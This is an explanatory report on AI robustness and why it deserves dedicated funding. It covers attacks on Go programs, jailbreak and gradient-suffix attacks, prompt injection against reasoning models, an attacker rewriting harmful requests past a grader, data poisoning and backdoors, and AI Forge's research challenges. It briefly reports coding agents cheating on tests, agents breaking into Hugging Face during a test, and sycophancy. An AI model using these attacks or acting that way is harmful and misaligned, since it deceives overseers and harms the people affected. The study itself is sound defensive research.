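KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences: more training on ring positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. They trained new adversaries against each.

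| Defended program | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | New strategy without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
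| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the strategy without a ring, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then uses a rule against repeated positions to stop it from recovering. The vision transformer was weaker than KataGo but reached the level of top human players with enough search. Its defeat suggests that the convolutional network doesn't cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that the program learns only from games against itself, since a program that never builds or attacks such rings gets little practice at judging them.

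The defences had some effect. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won almost none at 4,096, and defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. The defended programs lost because the attackers could adapt, often with a small fraction of the defender's computation. Tseng and colleagues report that another team's network, part convolutional and part transformer, performed better than a conventional one on a set of ring positions but remained vulnerable.

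Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit in this way, so the win rates don't carry over to other systems. But one clear case refutes the idea that superhuman capability guarantees robustness.

### Occasional and dependable success

KataGo was dependable against ordinary opponents. Many AI agents aren't dependable even under the conditions of their own tests, which is a different weakness from poor robustness. METR's time horizons measure this weakness. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for the AI model's chance of success as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success.

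An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which credits the figure to Ethan Mollick. Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time therefore has to give it tasks no more than about a fifth as long as those they could give it if 50% were enough.

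Most employers would want a success rate above 80%. If the curve through these two points kept its shape, a 99% success rate would be possible only on tasks of about four minutes or less. This is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The longer figure is also uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. When it expanded the test suite, METR (2026) reported that 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. According to The Decoder, only five would take 16 hours or more. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, have clear instructions, and can be scored automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than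 when it was scored automatically. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the task, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

METR has published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

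The difference between the 50% and 80% horizons is a rough measure of consistency. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results show inconsistency in the strict sense. The consistent failures reflect limits of capability. The distinction matters to users, who can learn to avoid tasks that an agent always fails but can't predict which attempt at a task with mixed results will go wrong.

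Neither horizon measures robustness, because both come from the same runs, with the same instructions and tools. Treating task length as the modifier and the success rate as the target would still measure capability, since longer tasks are usually harder. To test robustness, METR would have to repeat the tasks under changed conditions, for example with reworded instructions or a tool that stops working halfway through, and measure how far the horizon moved. An agent's 50% horizon of 16 hours could stay the same under those changes or fall by more than half.

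## Whether more capable systems are more robust

If robustness improved as time horizons lengthened, developers could leave it to ordinary progress. Testing this requires checking whether failures under changed conditions, attacks and flawed objectives become rarer as general capability rises, without any work aimed at them. Most released models have had some training against such failures, so comparing an old model with a new one mixes the effect of that training with the effect of capability.

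There are plausible arguments on both sides. One is that a sufficiently intelligent system would not classify a photograph differently because someone slightly changed a few pixels. But people are intelligent and still fall for optical illusions, and attackers can use more capable systems too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) lists many such arguments and concludes that they predict measured results poorly.

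### Which robustness tests follow capability

Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for a model's general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model's capability score is then a weighted sum:

capability score of model i = Σ over j of w_j × B_ij

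B_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j. The weights w_j come from principal component analysis, which finds the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible while their squares add up to 1. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would have a total of about 3.5. These totals alone accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results.

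They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They also compared each safety ranking with the amount of computation that went into training. For image classifiers, ImageNet accuracy served as the capability score. A positive number means that more capable models were more robust:

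| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong | 97.9% | |
| ANLI | Sentences that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, swapped words and rewritten sentences | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger word changes | 45.8% | 48.5% |
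| GCG | Jailbreaks found by following the gradient | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote and shared | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| PGD | Harmful pixel changes of up to 8/255 | −41.8% | |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% | −22.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

The high correlations come mostly from fixed sets of difficult inputs. ANLI and ImageNet-A collected cases that defeated the models of the time, and for a newer model these are just hard questions. AdvGLUE alters its questions, but this barely affects how models rank, since scores on the unaltered questions already had a 61.7% correlation with capability. More capable models did no better against jailbreaks and gradient attacks.

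These results don't show that capability made them worse. If there were no real relation, the correlation across 26 models would fall between about −39% and 39% in 95% of cases. Two of the three jailbreak results are within that range, and the third is just outside it. The PGD figure comes from 63 adversarially trained image classifiers, so it doesn't cover classifiers without such training. On RobustBench, the ordinary network, which had no adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of zero.

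Correlations of this kind don't establish a cause, because the developers of the most capable models may also have done the most safety training. A weak model may look robust to jailbreaks only because it can't carry out the harmful request. A correlation also doesn't show how large an improvement is. If every model in a series resisted one more attack in a thousand than the model before it, the correlation would be 100%, and the best model might still fail most of the time.

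### Changed conditions

Greater capability improves robustness most when conditions change. For many natural shifts in photographs, accuracy under the shift rises linearly with ordinary accuracy, and the 97.9% on ImageNet-A fits that pattern. The tissue slides from new hospitals were an exception. There are fewer comparable results for language models, but several tests from 2026 change something that ordinary benchmarks keep fixed.

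*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) forced models to depart from their usual wording without changing the prompt. Whenever a model was about to begin a new word, software blocked its first choice, or its first few, and the model had to continue with the next one. To avoid measuring capability again, the researchers considered only problems that a model solved under normal conditions and calculated the share it still solved with blocking.

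They tested four families of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training. The share of correct answers a model kept generally rose with size. It also rose with instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On grade-school mathematics problems, with only the first choice blocked, Qwen2.5-7B kept 8% of its correct answers before instruction tuning and 48% after it. Nobody designs instruction tuning for this kind of stress, so the gain was a side effect, and the tuned model still lost more than half its correct answers. In the Llama-3 family, tuning helped at 70 billion parameters but not at around 8 billion. When the task was to write Python programs, every model lost almost all its correct answers, because Python has no synonyms for words like "return".

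Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, changed something that a person reading the text would never notice. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there are usually many ways to split the same sentence. Models train almost entirely on one standard split. Ghosh and Jyothi gave three models the same questions in 27 languages with random alternative splits, and then one character at a time:

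| Model | Average score with standard tokens | Share of score lost, random split | Share of score lost, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama and Qwen are almost equally capable by the ordinary score, but Llama lost about twice as much as Qwen. Gemma, the most capable, lost a larger share of its score than Qwen when the text was split into single characters, though it still scored higher, at about 59% against 55%. The comparison is between model families rather than sizes, so it can't separate the effect of scale from other differences between the three companies' models. Further training on varied splits of English text reduced the problem in other languages too.

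Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, offer a theory of why size should help. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For a simplified one-layer model, they derive a limit on the worst error when the tasks shift:

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small remainder

Here ρ is the size of the shift, d is the number of input features, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. Model size enters through m, the width of each attention head. Attention heads combine information from different parts of the prompt. C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. Quadrupling m halves the second term, so by that term alone the model can tolerate twice the shift. In simulations with m between 4 and 1,024, the tolerable shift grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5.

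The title claims more than the formula supports. The third term doesn't contain m, so under a large shift the guarantee improves only with more examples. With 100 examples and C₂ = 1/2, the value given in the proof, a developer who accepts 0.2 of additional error has no guarantee once ρ exceeds 2, however large m is. Developers also tend to enlarge language models more by adding layers and heads than by widening each head. Zhang and colleagues present their tests on 21 real models, with up to 7 billion parameters, only as qualitative support.

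### Attacks on larger models

Comparing models that differ in little besides size comes closer to isolating the effect of size than a correlation across many companies' models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia, a series of open research models trained on the same text. The researchers turned ten of these, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, into classifiers for six tasks, such as recognizing spam. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The main attack, GCG, uses the gradient to choose ten tokens to add to the end of the text. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right before it, which keeps ordinary errors out of the result.

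Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size gave some benefit on two tasks and no clear benefit on two others.

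In one test, chat versions of Qwen2.5 did get steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack as model size increased. But these versions had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it.

Their own adversarial training supports that explanation. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. Larger models were also more robust when the attacker moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through it. When the attacker put the tokens at the beginning,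 training did not reliably protect any model.

Attackers also benefit from more compute. Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more for adversarial training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before. For example, if the attacker's compute grew with the square root of the defender's, a defender who used four times as much would only double the compute needed for an attack.

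Larger models did shift this balance in the defender's favor, and if the trend continued, defense would eventually take less compute than attack, though this extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. The defender also has an advantage that the comparison of growth rates leaves out. The attacker has to spend compute again on every input, while one round of training protects the model on all of them.

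Image classifiers also benefit from combining size with targeted training. Wang and colleagues enlarged both the model and the data for adversarial training on ImageNet, to about a billion parameters and about five billion examples. They reached 71% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, more than ten points above earlier work, according to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025).

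### Attacks on models that reason for longer

Zaremba and colleagues mainly study another way to use computation, letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Longer reasoning improves ordinary performance on many tasks. If it also made attacks fail, this would be a case where robustness came with capability.

The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, tested the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models without training them against these attacks. In one set of tests, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker might want the model to answer 42 or to give the correct answer plus one. One method was to fill the passage with solved examples that all contained the attacker's kind of error. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate approached zero as the model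 reasoned for longer. With longer reasoning, instructions hidden in a web page also stopped working in most settings.

The decline wasn't always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, a little extra reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some reasoning to work out what the attacker wanted.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview by hand, without knowing how long it would reason. They kept going until they had found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of reasoning, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels:

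| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attacker who needs an average of 22.6 attempts instead of 11.0 has to try about twice as many times but still gets through. The averages are also rough, since each is based on 20 successes. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the margin of error on 22.6 would be about ten attempts either way. The lowest level is clearly the weakest, but the table is weak evidence for the order of the rest.

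Longer reasoning did little against an automated attacker that could rewrite harmful requests. The attacker usually removed the obvious bad intent, so that a question about hiding suicide plans from a helpline became a general question about online privacy. At every level of reasoning, the model answered and the automatic grader counted the answer as a success for the attacker. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules, which many such answers didn't break. That is a fair criticism of the grader, but real attackers can use the same trick. More reasoning helps a model apply its rules only if they are clear.

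Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. The researchers found a prompt that tries to make the model reason less, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust, but found that it consistently makes them less robust when the intermediate reasoning is accessible. One reason could be that each extra step gives the model another chance to reveal something it shouldn't.

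*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more familiar, so models that are already robust should gain the most from reasoning for longer. If this is right, longer reasoning adds to targeted robustness work but doesn't replace it, much like model size in the experiments of Howe and colleagues.

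### Flawed objectives

Greater capability is less likely to help when the objective is wrong. For example, a more capable version of the racing boat would circle the harbor faster and collect more points.

The closest evidence in Ren and colleagues concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to repeat whatever answer the user prefers. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, with a correlation of −66.8% between capability and avoiding sycophancy. They also scored higher on tests of which replies people prefer, with correlations between capability and score of 78.7% on MT-Bench and 62.1% on Chatbot Arena. This is the pattern one would expect if approval were used as a substitute for answer quality.

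But rewards for approval can't be the whole cause, because base models, which had not yet been trained for chat, showed nearly the same correlation (−65.6%). Perhaps a model that predicts human writing well learns that people often agree with whoever they are talking to.

Ren and colleagues also used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that record whether an agent seeks power or harms others. The scores had a −49.9% correlation with capability, so more capable models tended to behave worse, but only slightly, since the scores differed little from model to model.

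Newer coding agents don't show a single trend. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests, but in SpecBench weaker models had larger gaps. A more capable agent can find more loopholes but needs them less. Its training also affects whether it uses the ones it finds.

Learned objectives are a partial exception. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models withstood more optimization, at least according to another model's scores.

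Targeted training also helps reward models. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model by editing a bad reply until it scored higher than a good one. Training the model on a mixture of attacks cut the success rate of gradient-guided word swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%, but cut that of natural-sounding swaps chosen by a language model only from 99.3% to 97.0%. These rates are high partly because the attacker could make up to 512 edits.

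Tamber and colleagues then trained language models with two versions of a larger reward model, one hardened and one ordinary, each with 8 billion parameters. A separate model compared the replies. It preferred those of the language model trained with the hardened version 46.1% of the time and those of the other 39.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. The language model trained with the hardened version also stayed closer to its starting point, as one would expect if training had exploited fewer of the reward model's mistakes.

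### Better models and better safeguards

Most of these experiments used open models far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Zaremba and colleagues ran their tests of reasoning time on commercial models, but those are now several generations old. Finding out whether the leading models of 2026 are more robust than their predecessors would require comparing them directly. The obvious place to look for such comparisons is in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models.

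Such a comparison is easy to get wrong. A company may add a filter that checks requests or replies, so that the finished product resists attacks better even if the model inside it doesn't. Suppose a company reports these results for two generations:

| | Older product | Newer product |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed against the model alone | 10% | 12% |
| Share of those that the filter misses | 5% | 2% |
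| Attacks that succeed against the whole product | 0.5% | 0.24% |

The product now fails half as often, but the model itself has become slightly easier to attack. Customers of the finished product are better off, while anyone who uses the model without the filter is worse off. Attackers can also target the filter, which is a classifier of the kind Howe and colleagues tested in their experiments.

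The attacks have to be comparable too. If the company reuses last year's attacks, the newer model may have trained on them, and a better result may show only that the attacks are outdated, as happened with ANLI. If it designs new attacks for the new model, the results aren't comparable with last year's unless someone also designs equally strong attacks for the old one. A fair comparison would give the same attackers the same number of attempts against both models, with the safeguards off and then on, and would report how many harmless requests each version refused.

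### Fewer failures and more harm

Even a real improvement in the failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk in terms of both the probability and the severity of harm, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. For a system in wide use, a simple version is

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure

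Suppose an assistant handles a million tasks a month and fails on 2% of them, and each failure does $10 of damage. The expected damage is $200,000 a month. Its successor fails on only 0.5% of tasks, but people trust it with ten million tasks a month, and each failure does $30 of damage because the successor can send payments and change files without asking. The expected damage is now $1.5 million a month.

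Capability can raise each of these numbers. People give more work to a system that does it well, and they check it less. A jailbreak also gives an attacker more when the model knows more. Ren and colleagues found that knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons was closely correlated with general capability (81% to 88%), and they reject the idea that AI necessarily becomes safer as it becomes more capable. The failure rate depends on the attackers, whose tools also improve. The automated attacker that got around o1's rules was a reasoning model, smaller than those usually needed for hard problems.

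More tasks also bring more benefits. Someone deciding whether to use the assistant for one task should consider the failure rate and how much harm a failure would do, while a regulator or an insurer has to consider the total harm. If the newer assistant handles ten times as many tasks and each failure does three times the damage, the failure rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.07% for it to do less total harm than the old one.

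## The argument for dedicated funding

Cutting a failure rate from 2% to below 0.07% takes work that somebody has to pay for. The argument for giving robustness research money of its own, separate from what companies spend on making AI systems more capable, has five premises:

1. Robustness failures do serious harm.
2. Ordinary work on capability will not remove them.
3. The organisations that could pay for robustness research spend too little on it.
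4. More money would buy progress.
5. A separate budget works better than leaving the research to product teams.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If companies already spent enough, public money might only replace theirs. If funding led to no progress, serious harm would be a reason to restrict where people use AI systems, but not to fund research. A premise can also be true for one kind of robustness and false for another.

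### Who has called for the research

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark made an early case in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which accompanied an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They used "robust" broadly to cover whether a system meets its formal requirements, whether those requirements are the right ones, whether outsiders can manipulate the system, and whether people can still correct it once it is running. They also described a cycle in which even small gains in performance become worth large sums, which attracts more money for research. Capability research therefore needs no special fund, but the same cycle would fund robustness research only as far as customers pay extra for robustness. Later that year, the institute awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 research teams, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk.

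*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), turned a general worry about AI safety into problems that machine learning researchers could work on. Its five problems included distribution shift and reward hacking, and it treated deliberate attacks as a related field. The paper matters to the funding argument mainly because it stated these problems clearly, and it's hard to spend money well on a vague problem.

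In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues listed robustness first among four unsolved problems in machine learning safety, and argued for starting work early. They cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four color theorem, which had a flaw that went unnoticed for eleven years. A safety method may need equally long scrutiny, and a large budget provided late can't make up for the lost time.

FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation that worked on the attacks against KataGo, gave a different reason in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many plans for keeping advanced AI under control use one AI system to judge another, so a weakness in the judge that would be a nuisance in a product could make the safety plan fail. FAR AI recommended work on robustness itself and on control methods that would still work if the judge had weaknesses.

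Ziosi and colleagues make the least direct case for funding. They list open problems at each stage of managing the risks of general-purpose AI and sort them by cause: scientists don't agree on an answer, new AI safety practices conflict with established risk management, or organisations fail to do what everyone agrees they should. Research money suits the problems that lack scientific agreement, but enforcement or more staff would probably do more where organisations fail to act. They also warn that an area with few listed problems may be poorly understood rather than well developed, so a funder shouldn't divide a budget by counting problems.

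Most of these agendas come from people who work on the problems they list and might receive some of the money. Their agreement is good evidence that the problems are unsolved, but weaker evidence that funding work on them is the best use of a budget.

### How much harm there has been

Robustness failures have caused real harm, but much of the best-known evidence comes from experiments. In Thailand, patients whose photographs the system rejected had to travel to another clinic, and agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a test. But Zech and colleagues built their pneumonia detectors for research, and KataGo's failures led only to lost games.

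Some failures are also hard to notice. Anita Nikolich of the University of Illinois, who leads a project on securing the AI that scientists use, says a firewall is unlikely to catch a poisoned dataset that leads to a plausible but slightly wrong result (Help Net Security, *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI*, 2026). If she is right, a count of known incidents would be too low. But we can't infer from this how many incidents are missing, and a lack of recorded harm is not itself evidence of hidden harm.

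The premise therefore depends largely on harm that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic named "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The disclosure is little evidence of how likely such a disaster is, since companies have legal reasons to mention remote risks to investors.

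A $40 million research programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a single $10 billion accident by 0.4 percentage points, because 0.004 × $10 billion is $40 million. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of such a rare event, so supporters and sceptics of the premise are both relying on judgement. Someone who thinks large accidents are possible at all will readily believe that the programme could achieve a reduction of this size.

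On the second premise, greater capability tends to help when conditions change (distribution shift) but has helped much less against attacks. It can also make a system better at pursuing a flawed objective. The case for separate funding is therefore weaker for distribution shift, which ordinary progress already partly addresses.

### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Suppose a piece of research costs C and would prevent harm worth B, and that the company bears a share s of that harm through lost customers, lawsuits and repairs. The research is worthwhile for society if B > C, but it is worthwhile for the company only if

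s × B > C

Suppose robustness work costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm. A company that bears 10% of that harm would save only $5 million, so it won't pay for the work, but a company that bears 30% would save $15 million and will pay for it.

The obvious objection to the third premise is that companies already lose customers when their systems fail. This would mean that s in the formula is high, and it often will be. A bank whose AI assistant sends account details to a stranger knows which product did it and can switch to another. Companies also work on these problems. Researchers at OpenAI ran most of the tests of whether longer reasoning defeats attacks, and Google's team changed its procedure in Thailand during the study.

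The risk of losing customers gives developers a strong incentive to make AI systems robust when the customer suffers the failure, notices it and can go elsewhere. But Hugging Face hadn't bought the OpenAI agents that harmed it. Buyers can't see a backdoor, or tell from an average test score which inputs an attacker would find. Public concern alone doesn't make up for this. Tom's Hardware reports a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models, but people can say so without giving anything up, and what they buy would be better evidence.

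Competition can also discourage companies from funding research that would benefit them all. Suppose five companies would each save $5 million from the same $10 million piece of research. Together they would save $25 million, but none would gain by paying for it alone, and each would prefer to read the results after a rival has paid. This is the best economic reason for outside funding, but it applies mainly to published results, since a company can keep a filter secret and gain an advantage from it. The five companies could also fund the research without public money by sharing the cost.

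So the third premise is probably true of shared knowledge, such as reliable ways to test defences, and of harm to outsiders. It is much less convincing for failures that annoy paying customers every day.

### What funders have paid for

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, estimated in 2024 that safety accounted for about 2% of the AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022. Robustness research is only part of that 2%. The figure is a share of articles, not of funding, and it excludes research that companies don't publish. It also can't show that 2% is too little, because nobody has worked out what the right share would be.

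Governments and philanthropists have supported robustness directly for several years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the American military's research funder, launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to find new ways of protecting military AI, according to ExecutiveGov. GARD's researchers also released public software for testing defences. DARPA's funding later began to move from building defences towards finding out how systems fail. It planned a programme to assess the vulnerabilities of AI on the battlefield, and looked for people who could build automated attack tools, use electronic warfare against AI systems or make physical objects that fool them.

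The US National Science Foundation and the charity Open Philanthropy set up the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in 2023. They planned to spend $20 million and awarded $10.9 million in the first round. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas, including attacks on AI systems. The British government announced £8.5 million for research on systemic AI safety in 2024, and its AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. Robustness was one of several subjects in these programmes, so it received only part of this money.

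VERITAS, the project Nikolich leads, is a small example of what such money can buy. It has a three-year NSF grant of $896,000, Help Net Security reports. It will try out standard records of where scientific models and datasets came from. It will also pay for an engineer at a supercomputing centre to scan model files for malicious behavior, check software for weaknesses and examine how much freedom agents have. Students will practise spotting poisoned data. Most of this work applies existing methods, so it could succeed even if nobody finds a better defence.

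### AI Forge

The most explicit public statement of the argument comes from AI Forge, a programme that DARPA and NSF developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. The idea came from America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability means making a system's behaviour understandable to people, and control means making sure the system does what its operators intend. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies met to agree on the research problems. DARPA published fifteen of them in June, five on each subject.

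DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers, argues that military and intelligence work needs systems that can act in life-or-death situations, faster than people can supervise them, while keeping private data separate and meeting strict certification rules. It states the third premise almost word for word: these needs lack "immediate commercial payoff", so private industry concentrates on other things and the problems remain "underfunded and under-explored".

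The five challenges on adversarial robustness cover more than altered images or jailbreaks:

| Subject | The difficulty | What DARPA wants |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised training data | Nobody can vouch for all the data from the internet, and a small, fixed number of bad files can plant a backdoor | Limits on how much suspect data can influence a model, and tests that reveal a backdoor's effects |
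| Attackers who adapt | An AI attacker could send thousands of probes a second and learn from them | Models of the attacker's strategy, and defences that detect probing and respond during use |
| Groups of agents | One subverted agent can deceive the others | Rules of cooperation that tolerate untrustworthy members, and ways to isolate them |
| Systems that keep learning in use | An attacker can poison the new data slowly | Ways to tell an attack from harmless distribution shift, and to undo the damage without full retraining |
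| Measurement | Improvised tests can't support a decision to certify a system | Shared measures of performance under adaptive attack, with realistic threat models and repeatable tests |

Telling an attack from a harmless shift will be especially hard, because an attacker can choose data that look like an ordinary change in conditions. Some aims are also very ambitious, such as DARPA's goal of groups of agents that by design cannot be manipulated into catastrophic failures. Even the proofs for certified image classifiers hold only for a stated range of changes, and nobody has an equally clear way to state everything that could go wrong in a group of agents.

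DARPA's AI Forge devotes a whole research area to adversarial inputs and places wrongly specified objectives and goal misgeneralization in its control area. Changed conditions have no separate area, though one of the control challenges is to develop tests that disrupt an agent's surroundings and estimate the risk of rare, catastrophic failures. This division fits the evidence fairly well, since capability research already improves robustness to changed conditions more than it improves the other two kinds.

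DARPA's claim about commercial payoff fits some of the challenges better than others. Few ordinary customers need an agent that can work across several levels of secrecy without leaking information between them. But any company that sells agents would profit from stopping attackers who adapt, and any company that trains models on internet data has reason to worry about poisoning. Eight leading companies helped choose the problems, which could mean that they would have worked on them anyway, or that they see them as important but too slow or uncertain to pay for themselves.

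Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, gives a more convincing reason in the launch statement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026). Companies have the large models and the computing power, universities do deep research and train new people, and some work needs both. This reason would justify giving universities access to models and computing power even if companies were already spending plenty on robustness.

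The sums are small. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities in June, described several awards a year for projects of up to a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, says on its *About AI Forge* page that the first round was limited to $1.5 million per project, including labor and overhead. Applicants had to estimate computing costs separately, outside that limit. Each university could propose only one project, on one challenge, and the project's leader had to spend at least 20% of their time on it.

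A Department of War press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, puts AI Forge at $40 million but doesn't say over how many years. The whole sum would pay for 26 projects at the first-round limit, an average of fewer than two for each of the fifteen original challenges. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) concerns a single programme on using AI in science. AI Forge has less than 1% of that sum, and robustness is only one of its subjects. The comparison shows where the government's priorities lie, but not how much robustness research would be enough.

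DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request and sees them as proof of urgent national demand. They show that many universities would like to take part, but universities usually respond when a funder announces grants. The number is therefore weak evidence that the problems are underfunded or that 130 teams could make progress on them.

In late August 2026, the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. Applications for the first round had closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. AI Forge therefore shows what a government considers worth funding, but it isn't yet evidence that the funding works.

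DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes the second round, which has nine challenges in four areas. The new area, assurance, concerns whether people can justify trusting a system for a particular mission. Adversarial robustness now has two challenges instead of five, one on keeping a mission going while attackers adapt and one on restoring secure operation after an attack or disruption. Poisoned data, continual learning and measurement no longer have their own robustness challenges, though the new headings are broad enough to cover some of that work. Frequent revision keeps the programme up to date with a fast-moving field, but it also makes it risky for a university to build a team around a problem that may be dropped from the list in six months.

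### Does money buy progress?

Rando and colleagues warn that another ten years of research on adversarial inputs may fail to produce meaningful progress. They argue that after a decade of considerable effort, progress has been slow even on toy problems such as small changes to images, and that poor evaluations have often held it back. They think language models have made the problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront* quotes government researchers at NIST, who wrote in 2024 that available defences "lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks".

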